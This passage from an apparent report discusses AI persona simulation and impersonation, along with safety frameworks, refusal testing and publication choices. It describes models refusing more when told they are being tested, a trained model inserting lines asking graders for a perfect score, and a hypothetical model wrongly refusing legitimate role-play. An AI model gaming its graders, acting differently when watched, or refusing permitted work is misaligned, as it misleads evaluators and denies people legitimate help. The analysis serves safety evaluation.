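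The simulated customers were also too polite, using words such as "please" or "thank you" in 39.2% of their messages, compared with 19.9% for people. People were solely at fault in 62.2% of their failed conversations, often because they had misunderstood or only partly followed the task. Simulated customers were solely at fault in 40.0% of theirs. A developer who tests with simulated customers may therefore overlook real customers' confusion. Telling the simulated customers to be less polite reduced the politeness gap for some groups, so the problem is partly the model's default behaviour.

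### Speaking for a group

Social scientists want to use models for pilot studies, or even in place of human participants. The main objections come from Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson (2024), in *Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten*. They compared four models with 3,200 people across 16 American identities defined by race, gender, age and disability. For each identity, they collected answers from members of the group, outsiders imitating a member, and models told to speak from a member's perspective.

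They found that models often misportray a group by answering the way outsiders imagine its members would. When asked what life is like in American society, the models gave answers significantly closer to outsiders' imitations than to group members' own answers in 23 of 24 comparisons for White people, 18 for people with impaired vision and 16 for non-binary people. The 24 comparisons are not independent, because they use six overlapping measures for each of four models. Speaking as a person with impaired vision, GPT-4 answered a question about immigration by mentioning that it could not fully see the crowds at the border. The researchers attribute this to the training data, because text that mentions blindness may well come from a sighted writer, and blind people writing about immigration seldom mention their sight.

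The models also made members of the same group too alike. Across 100 responses to a question, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 tended to cover only three of the five possible positions. Making the word choice more random did not fix this, because GPT-4 began writing nonsense before its answers became as varied as people's.

Those models date from 2023, but flattening remains a problem and may help to explain why newer models exaggerate the importance of identity. The share of variation in people's answers that group membership explains is

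share = B / (B + W),

where B is the variation between groups and W is the variation within them. Suppose B is 1 and W is 9, both invented, so that identity explains 10%. A model that gets every group's average right but reduces W to 1 would make identity explain 50%. If the model also doubles the distance between the groups, B becomes 4 and the share rises to 80%.

*When Synthetic Users Fail*, which tests models including Claude Sonnet 4.6, reports larger distortions. Political leaning explains about 1.5% of the variation in Americans' confidence in banks but up to roughly 67% of the variation in a model's answers. When researchers used the models to choose which group a product team should target, the models chose the wrong group in 50% to 72% of cases, and larger models did no better.

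Other recent evidence seems to point the opposite way. *How Well Do Large Language Models Capture Human Personality?* (2026) reports that models often give nearly the same answers when simulating groups of people who answer very differently. Both findings can be true if models exaggerate some traits and ignore others. *The Chameleon's Limit* (2026) offers some support for this, since the models it tested kept a persona's gender and country in their writing but lost its age and social class.

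Pilot studies can tolerate some of these errors. *Distribution-First Population Simulation* (2026) cites earlier work in which 68% to 83% of effects that were absent in people appeared as significant in synthetic data. A false effect wastes money if researchers then test it on people, but becomes a published finding if they don't. Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson similarly consider it more acceptable to supplement human participants than to replace them. Part of their objection to replacement would apply even if the simulations were perfectly accurate, because groups such as disabled people have long had others speak for them.

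### Would better benchmarks fix it?

One reply is that the field is young and needs better tests. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) generated about a million personas for *LLM Generated Persona is a Promise with a Catch*. They found that the more detail a model had added to the personas, the further the simulated opinions moved from real ones. With the most detailed personas, the Democrats won every state in one simulation of the 2024 presidential election. The researchers conclude that persona generation needs to become a science, with large datasets and benchmarks to check it.

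*Whose Personae?* (Batzner, Stocker and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 63 papers that used synthetic personas. Of these, 65% did not discuss whether the personas were representative, 43% aimed at an undefined "general population", and 60% used artificial settings unlike how people really use models. The review is strong evidence that researchers seldom check their personas, but it does not measure how wrong the personas are, because it looked at what the papers reported and did not compare their personas with real populations.

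Better benchmarks would help if they tested whether simulated people resemble real ones. A comparison with simple statistical predictions, as in *When Synthetic Users Fail*, can show a company that its simulated customers are useless before it relies on them. But a benchmark that rewards models for following their personas closely could make simulations less realistic. In *The Chameleon's Limit*, the models that did this best exaggerated personality differences far beyond those found in people, and training models on personas made the simulated population narrower. The study tested mostly small and medium-sized open models, so the strongest current models may behave differently.

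A simulated customer who is less polite, makes ordinary mistakes and writes in a believable dialect would be a better test of software, but would also be more useful to an impostor.

### Which uses need posing?

The uses differ in what they require of the model and in who meets the persona.

| Use | What it needs | Who meets the persona |
|---|---|---|
| Tax help for migrants | Knowing and serving | Nobody |
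| Practice patient or witness | Posing | A trainee who knows it is simulated |
| Simulated customer | Posing | The software under test |
| Pilot survey | Predicting a group's answers | The researcher, if anyone |

Pilot surveys may not need impersonation either, though this is less obvious than for other uses because researchers usually run them by giving the model a persona. The models in *When Synthetic Users Fail* came much closer to people's answers when they estimated percentages than when they answered as individuals, so personas may even be unhelpful.

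Practice patients and simulated customers have to stay in character, but they don't have to deceive anyone. The cancer patient in Haut's trial was visibly an animation, and the trainees still learned from her. In the SimPatient trial, the students were taught how language models work before they started.

### Training away the deception

None of these uses requires deceiving anyone, so developers could try to keep a model's cultural knowledge while training it not to make deceptive claims about its identity. Whether a statement is deceptive depends on what the audience knows: a simulated patient who says she is frightened misleads nobody in a training program, but sending the same words to a stranger with a request for money would be fraud. A model could therefore play any character for a user who has set up the scene and still tell the truth to anyone who sincerely asks whether they are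 talking to a person, which evaluators can test.

The rule is hard to apply because the model sees only text. *Deep Persona* (Dror, Elyoseph and colleagues, 2026) describes simulated patients for training therapists. Their instructions strictly forbid breaking character, since a patient who suddenly becomes an assistant ruins the exercise. But a trainee testing the patient might type the same question as a victim of deception who is having doubts. The training program can solve this with an on-screen notice that the patient is simulated, but then honesty depends on the program, and a dishonest operator could remove the notice.

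Copying a model's output into other conversations is a bigger problem. The scammers behind the fake law firms mostly used ChatGPT to translate messages that they exchanged with victims themselves. Only the scammers talked to the model, and they knew it wasn't a lawyer, so nobody was deceived until they copied its words into another conversation. A stricter rule against writing "I am an attorney" would inconvenience novelists and real attorneys, and scammers could still add the sentence themselves.

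Cultural knowledge would still be useful to impostors even if models didn't impersonate anyone. An immigrant tenant and a scammer can both ask how an American lawyer would phrase a demand, and the scammer doesn't have to mention a false identity. Improvements meant to serve users better could help impostors too. The method that made the stories in Veselovsky's study less stereotyped might also make a fake Bengali persona more believable to Bengalis, though nobody has tested this.

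Anyone who can download a model can undo such training. One of the four models that Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson tested was Wizard Vicuna Uncensored, a small version of Llama that was already available in 2023. Its makers had removed moralising and other signs of safety training from the examples they trained it on.

Training models not to make deceptive claims would probably preserve most of the benefits, because the honest uses don't depend on those claims. But it would prevent only a small part of the misuse that OpenAI has described. It would do more against scams like "Date Bait", in which a chatbot posing as a flirtatious receptionist talked to the targets directly, because an honest model would have told any man who asked that she wasn't real.

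## How should evaluators test, report and release?

An evaluator who discovers that a model easily passes as a Finn or a lawyer has no ready-made rule for what to do next. The leading developers and the European Union have rules about manipulation or influence operations, but none of them treats cultural imitation as a separate risk category.

### What the current rules cover

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets out which capabilities need safeguards before the company releases a model. OpenAI removed persuasion from it in April 2025. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (OpenAI, 2025) gives priority to risks that are plausible, measurable, severe, "net new", and either instantaneous or irremediable. OpenAI now deals with persuasion through its rules for model behavior, its limits on political campaigning and lobbying, and its investigations of misuse. Shyam Krishna of RAND Europe, a research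 institute, told Fortune (2025) that OpenAI might now be treating persuasion as a matter for society and regulators. Cultural imitation would have trouble meeting the framework's criteria. It would be hard to call the risk new, because con artists posed as lawyers long before language models existed.

OpenAI addressed manipulation again in May 2026 in a separate document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it wrote partly to comply with the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. Like the code, the framework lists four risks: cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, loss of control over a model, and harmful manipulation, which includes influence operations and election interference. OpenAI sets three tiers of capability for each of the other risks but none for manipulation, where it calls its approach "exploratory". It believes monitoring after release may work better than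 testing before release.

Monitoring makes sense for influence operations, because a single request to polish a comment looks innocent and only the pattern across many requests reveals the purpose. But OpenAI can't monitor a model that runs on someone else's computer. Monitoring also can't show, before release, whether a new model impersonates people better than the last one.

The frauds described so far are also far smaller than the harms OpenAI had in mind. Its definition of systemic risk includes contributing to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses from a single incident. If each victim of a fake law firm lost $5,000, an invented figure, the firm would need 200,000 victims to reach $1 billion.

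OpenAI says the Preparedness Framework is still the foundation of its approach, but it promised a revision in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (August 2026). Its reasons concern hacking and the containment of its own models, not persuasion. In late September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* described a framework for its new training safeguards as still in progress.

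Google has gone further on manipulation. In September 2025, Google DeepMind (2025) announced a "critical capability level" for it, the level of ability at which a model without safeguards could pose a heightened risk of severe harm. Axios' *Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown* (2025) quotes the definition, which covers models that people could misuse to "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behaviors in identified high stakes contexts". In March 2026, Google DeepMind (2026) still called the level exploratory.

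Version 3.1 of Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), published in April, adds lower warning levels for some risks but not for manipulation. A model that reaches none of the levels is considered acceptable to release. A new model could therefore be much better at posing as a foreigner without triggering any further step under the framework, although Google's other safety practices would still apply.

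Anthropic's rules concern what people do with the model, so they prohibit using a Finnish persona to deceive people, but not writing as a Finn in itself. Anthropic's *An update on our election safeguards* (2026) describes a ban on deceptive political campaigns and on fake digital content meant to influence political debate, and it lists fake personas among the tactics of influence operations. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) reports on accounts that the company stopped from using Claude for influence operations, scams and fraud, among other harms.

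It is sensible to judge models by their effects on people. A model that passes as a Finn but persuades nobody should worry a regulator less than an openly artificial chatbot that changes people's votes. But with this approach, evaluators can't use a model's growing ability to pass as a member of a culture as an early warning.

### Why a refusal rate doesn't measure capability

Anthropic's election post reports two kinds of refusal test. One used 600 prompts, half of them harmful, such as attempts to generate election misinformation, and half legitimate, such as requests for campaign material. An appropriate response meant declining the harmful prompts and helping with the legitimate ones. Claude Opus 4.7 responded appropriately every time, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 did so 99.8% of the time, making one mistake.

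In the other test, simulated users worked through the tactics of an influence operation step by step over several messages. Sonnet 4.6 responded appropriately 90% of the time and Opus 4.7 94%. The scores may be lower because models are worse at recognising a bad purpose when it emerges gradually.

A score of 94% is less reassuring if the user can try again. If ten attempts were independent, the chance of at least one inappropriate response would be 1 − 0.94¹⁰, or 46%. For Sonnet 4.6, it would be 65%. Real attempts are not independent, and Anthropic might ban the account before the tenth. A successful influence operation would also take much more than one inappropriate response.

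None of these figures measures how well the models can run an influence campaign. In the simulated campaigns described earlier, Anthropic found that its latest models refused nearly every task with training and safeguards in place, but Mythos Preview and Opus 4.7 completed more than half without the safeguards. Anyone who saw only the refusals might have concluded that the models couldn't do the tasks.

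Refusals are even less informative about cultural imitation, because an impostor can get much of what they need from requests that no model should refuse, such as translating a letter. An evaluator who wants to know whether a model can pass as a member of a culture should therefore test a helpful-only version, or use a setting the model accepts, such as a research game with consenting players. Even then, the result is only a lower bound, which is how OpenAI treats a single attempt to draw out a capability. In the Turing test of GPT-4.5, a persona prompt doubled the model's success rate, so testing without that prompt would have understated its ability.

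### Do results in English carry over?

Most safety tests are in English, but evaluators of cultural imitation will often need results in other languages. In *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (October 2026), Garg, Mitra and colleagues tested whether models behave differently when told they are being tested, and whether the effect depends on the language. They gave four open-weight models 199 harmful and 200 harmless requests in English, Hindi, Bengali, Tamil, Telugu and Kannada. They presented each request once without a note and once with each of four notes about monitoring. The table gives the average change in refusals, in percentage points, compared with no note.

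| Note before the request | Harmful requests | Harmless requests |
|---|---|---|
| The company logs responses to improve its service | +2.5 | +0.4 |
| A safety team reviews the logs | +7.1 | +1.8 |
| A machine-style tag announces a safety test | +9.0 | +3.0 |
| A sentence announces a safety test | +13.8 | +3.9 |

Without the sentence announcing a test, the models refused harmful requests roughly four points less often in the Indic languages than in English. The sentence raised refusals by 14.4 points in the Indic languages and 10.6 in English, which brought the two to the same level. An evaluator who included it would have concluded that the models were equally careful in both.

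The announcement also made the models refuse more harmless requests. The refusal rate for these requests rose from 6.9% to 11.3% in the Indic languages, but by only 1.1 percentage points in English.

Few evaluators announce a test so plainly, and a model that only suspects it is being tested may react less. Garg and colleagues cite other research in which models that remarked on being tested hardly changed their behaviour. They tested medium-sized models with step-by-step reasoning switched off. Their automated grading was also less reliable in Telugu than in the other Indic languages. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, its agreement with a native speaker was 0.56 in Telugu and at least 0.85 in the others.

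The study did not involve impersonation, but it is a good reason not to assume that English results apply to other languages. A model might write less convincingly in Tamil than in English but be more willing to deceive in Tamil. An English test would then overstate its skill in Tamil and underestimate its willingness to deceive. Evaluators should test both skill and willingness in the language concerned, avoid signs that the model is being tested, and have native speakers check the grading.

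### Three ways to treat a cultural score

Evaluators could report a higher cultural score simply as progress. This is the usual practice, since none of the benchmarks described earlier publishes an impersonation result beside its scores. The best argument for it is fairness to the people whom models serve worst. Models already write the fluent American English that the fake lawyers wanted, and nobody asks for a misuse review each time it improves. Requiring a review for Bengali would slow down help for Bengali speakers because of a danger that no study has linked to the scores.

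No study has looked for the link, which weakens this argument. A higher score also may not mean progress. When Zhou and colleagues trained models to simulate people and had other models grade them, one model learned to insert lines into its dialogue saying that the relationship deserved a perfect score. It did so in roughly 20% to 25% of cases until the researchers added a detector and a penalty.

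A second option is to publish an impersonation result with every cultural score. Google DeepMind similarly measures how well a model manipulates separately from how often it tries. Publishing both results would gradually supply the missing evidence on whether cultural scores predict passing as an insider. It would also reveal models that score poorly on culture but still fool insiders, which a benchmark alone would miss.

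The obvious objection is that this would take too much time. At 100 ten-minute judgements per country, a benchmark covering 60 countries, as SocialCC does, would need about 1,000 hours of judging for every model it ranks. A university team could not spare that many hours, and most of them would go into models that no impostor would choose.

The third option is to restrict the test data, the specially trained models or the detailed results. The best argument for this is that publication is irreversible. A developer can correct a score or withdraw a hosted model, but can't recall weights that people have downloaded. But secrecy would stop members of a culture from checking how researchers have portrayed them, and would leave developers to judge their own models.

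These options suit different kinds of work. A quiz on Finnish tax rules or a test of how well a model helps local users measures little that is specific to impersonation, so it is reasonable to report progress and do nothing more. A developer who trains a model to sound like particular groups of people has a much stronger reason to run an impersonation test. Restrictions make the most sense for individual items that would clearly help an impostor.

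### A paired report on two invented models

Suppose a developer wants to offer one of its two models in Finland, and an evaluator measures five things. Finnish users rate each model's help, and Finnish judges try to tell a helpful-only version of each model from a real Finn. The evaluator then gives each model a persona and has a user sincerely ask whether they are talking to a person. Finally, each model receives requests for role-play that will plainly deceive someone outside the conversation, matched with similar but legitimate requests, such as playing a patient for a medical student. Without the legitimate requests, a model that refused everything would look perfectly safe. All the figures in this table are invented.

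| Measure | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Quality of help to Finnish users, out of 5 | 4.4 | 4.1 |
| Identification ratio with Finnish judges | 0.05 | 0.45 |
| Admits to being an AI when sincerely asked | 98% | 80% |
| Refuses openly deceptive requests | 95% | 70% |
| Wrongly refuses legitimate role-play | 22% | 4% |

Model A is more helpful, more honest and more cautious, but Finns can barely distinguish it from another Finn. With 100 independent judgements per model, the difference between the two identification ratios is about three standard errors, so it is unlikely to be due to chance.

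For an advice service about Finnish taxes and benefits, Model A is the better choice. It gives better answers and almost always discloses that it is an AI when a user asks. Its tendency to refuse to play characters doesn't matter because the service has no characters.

A medical school that wants simulated patients should probably prefer Model B, even though its patients would sound less Finnish, because Model A would refuse more than one exercise in five. Model B's poorer record of disclosing that it is an AI matters less here, because the school can tell students on the screen that the patient is an AI. A clearer explanation of the exercise might stop Model A from refusing, so the school should try that before deciding.

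The choice is harder for a general chatbot that anyone can use. If judges always have to choose, they mistake the model for the Finn in (1 − IR)/2 of cases, where IR is the identification ratio. That is 47.5% for Model A and 27.5% for Model B. Treating this as a rough guide to how often a target would be fooled,

successful deceptions = requests × share the model accepts × (1 − IR)/2.

The next table applies this to 1,000 requests from impostors. It assumes that the models never refuse a request that looks innocent.

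| Situation | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Hosted model, every request openly deceptive | 24 | 83 |
| Hosted model, half the requests look innocent | 249 | 179 |
| Public weights, with refusals trained away | 475 | 275 |

Model A refuses more requests than Model B, which would make it much safer if every impostor stated their purpose. But this advantage disappears once more than about 23% of the requests look innocent, and the real scammers' requests often looked innocent. If the developer publishes the weights, refusals offer little protection and Model B is safer.

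Evaluators should report the five measures separately, because averaging them into one safety score would hide all of this. They should also report the language, the prompts, the number of judges and who the judges were, as well as what access people will have to the model, because the ranking can reverse when access changes.

These numbers still say nothing about how many victims would pay. For that, the evaluator would need the uplift calculation.

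### What to publish

Test questions give an impostor almost no help. Asking what someone would tell their ten-year-old self doesn't help anyone pose as a Finn, and an impostor can't choose which questions they are asked in real life. The reason to keep some questions private is to stop developers from training on them. But if all of them are secret, local readers can't object to a bad one, such as a scene that treats a stereotype as a norm.

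Evaluators can usually publish the responses too. Garg and colleagues released all 47,880 of theirs with a content warning, even though some comply with harmful requests, and a model's casual remarks about hobbies are less sensitive than those.

Persona prompts are more useful to impostors, but ChatGPT 5.2 itself wrote the one used in the Finnish experiment. Keeping that prompt secret would have withheld very little from them and made the result impossible to verify. Researchers should normally publish prompts for ordinary characters. They have a better case for withholding a prompt refined over many rounds to defeat a particular check, such as a bank's questions to a caller.

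Transcripts of human conversations need more care. A few hundred messages can be enough to train a model to imitate their writer, so evaluators should not release private messages from identifiable people, even if those people consented to the study. Anonymous answers from many people reveal less, and an impostor can already find plenty of casual Finnish online.

The judges' explanations may be the most valuable part, because they show which clues gave a model away. A developer of a deceptive system could use them as a list of faults to fix. But other researchers also need them, because they can't check classifications from totals alone, and the Finnish researchers initially disagreed about many of theirs. Sharing the explanations with researchers who agree to conditions would meet most of that need.

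Releasing fine-tuned weights would help an impostor most, because they save the work of collecting data and training a model, and can be run without monitoring. Hosted access, with usage limits and a log of requests, would let other researchers test the model without releasing the weights. But those researchers could not inspect how the model works or train it further, which would hinder anyone studying how to detect imitation.

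How much risk the release of weights adds depends on what is already public. Google reasons in its framework that releasing a model probably adds little risk if similarly capable models with few safeguards are already available. The framework also allows the release of weights if the benefits outweigh the risks. The comparison should be based on how well models imitate, not on their general capability, because a small tuned model can imitate better than a more capable one.

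Publishing detailed results is a smaller problem. A public ranking of models by how well they convince Finns that they are Finnish would help an impostor, but the impostor could learn much the same by trying a few models. An evaluator could publish scores in broad bands and give the exact figures to developers and other researchers. The bands should still be narrow enough to show whether a new model differs from the last.

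### Safeguards for a model that simulates people

OdysSim is a useful test of these choices because Zhou and colleagues released its 21.4 million training interactions, 23 benchmark tasks, training methods and finished models. The training data cover 414 occupations and 358 demographic markers.

The result seems to add to what was already available. On an automated measure of how human a text sounds, their eight-billion-parameter model scored 11.9, compared with 4.2 for an ordinary assistant model of the same size and family and 7.0 for the best of the much larger commercial models tested. When it played customers of a shopping or airline service, its reactions matched those of real customers almost as closely as other real customers' did. Neither measure shows whether the model would fool an insider, but both results are reasons to test that.

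Zhou and colleagues' misuse statement, published in June 2026, is franker than most. Besides impersonation, it lists large-scale manipulative dialogue, synthetic participants whom researchers mistake for people, and products tuned to keep simulated users engaged in ways that harm real users. In response to these risks, they chose a licence aimed at research, documented the uses they discourage, removed personal information from the data and asked users to label outputs as synthetic.

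Removing personal information protects the people in the data. The other safeguards work only on users who intend to follow them. They may stop a company from passing off simulated survey answers as real ones, because it has a reputation and can be sued, but a scammer would ignore the licence and leave off the label.

Luo and colleagues, writing in April 2026 about simulations that inform government policy, argue for restricting when people may rely on a simulation, rather than restricting the technology itself. They propose three preconditions: simulations of marginalised groups should not count as neutral technical findings, nobody should simulate a population without its participation, and identifiable people should be accountable for the results.

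Members of the simulated group should help to choose the scenarios and outcomes before anyone builds the model, and should have a formal way to contest the results. If their experience contradicts the simulation, Luo and colleagues count that as a failure of the simulation. The organisation that commissions the work should not control its validation. Developers should also publish and keep updating a report on who built the simulation, how they checked it and how others have used it.

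A licence and a list of discouraged uses don't meet this standard, because they give the simulated people no say. Having two students review a tenth of a benchmark's scenes, as the CulturalPersonas team did, would not meet it either, because Luo and colleagues distinguish between asking people for feedback and letting them shape the work.

Their proposal would improve an impersonation test. Finns would be better than outside researchers at deciding which kind of Finn a model should play and what counts as a caricature. Independent validation would stop a developer from choosing easy judges or a flattering prompt. A continually updated report could record misuse that nobody foresaw at release.

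But the preconditions would not stop impostors, and Luo and colleagues did not design them to. They expect even voluntary guidelines to work in policymaking because few people build or use these simulations and elected officials must answer for their decisions. Fraudsters are not part of that small community. For a model like OdysSim's, the decision that affects fraudsters most is whether to publish the weights, so a developer should run the impersonation test before deciding.
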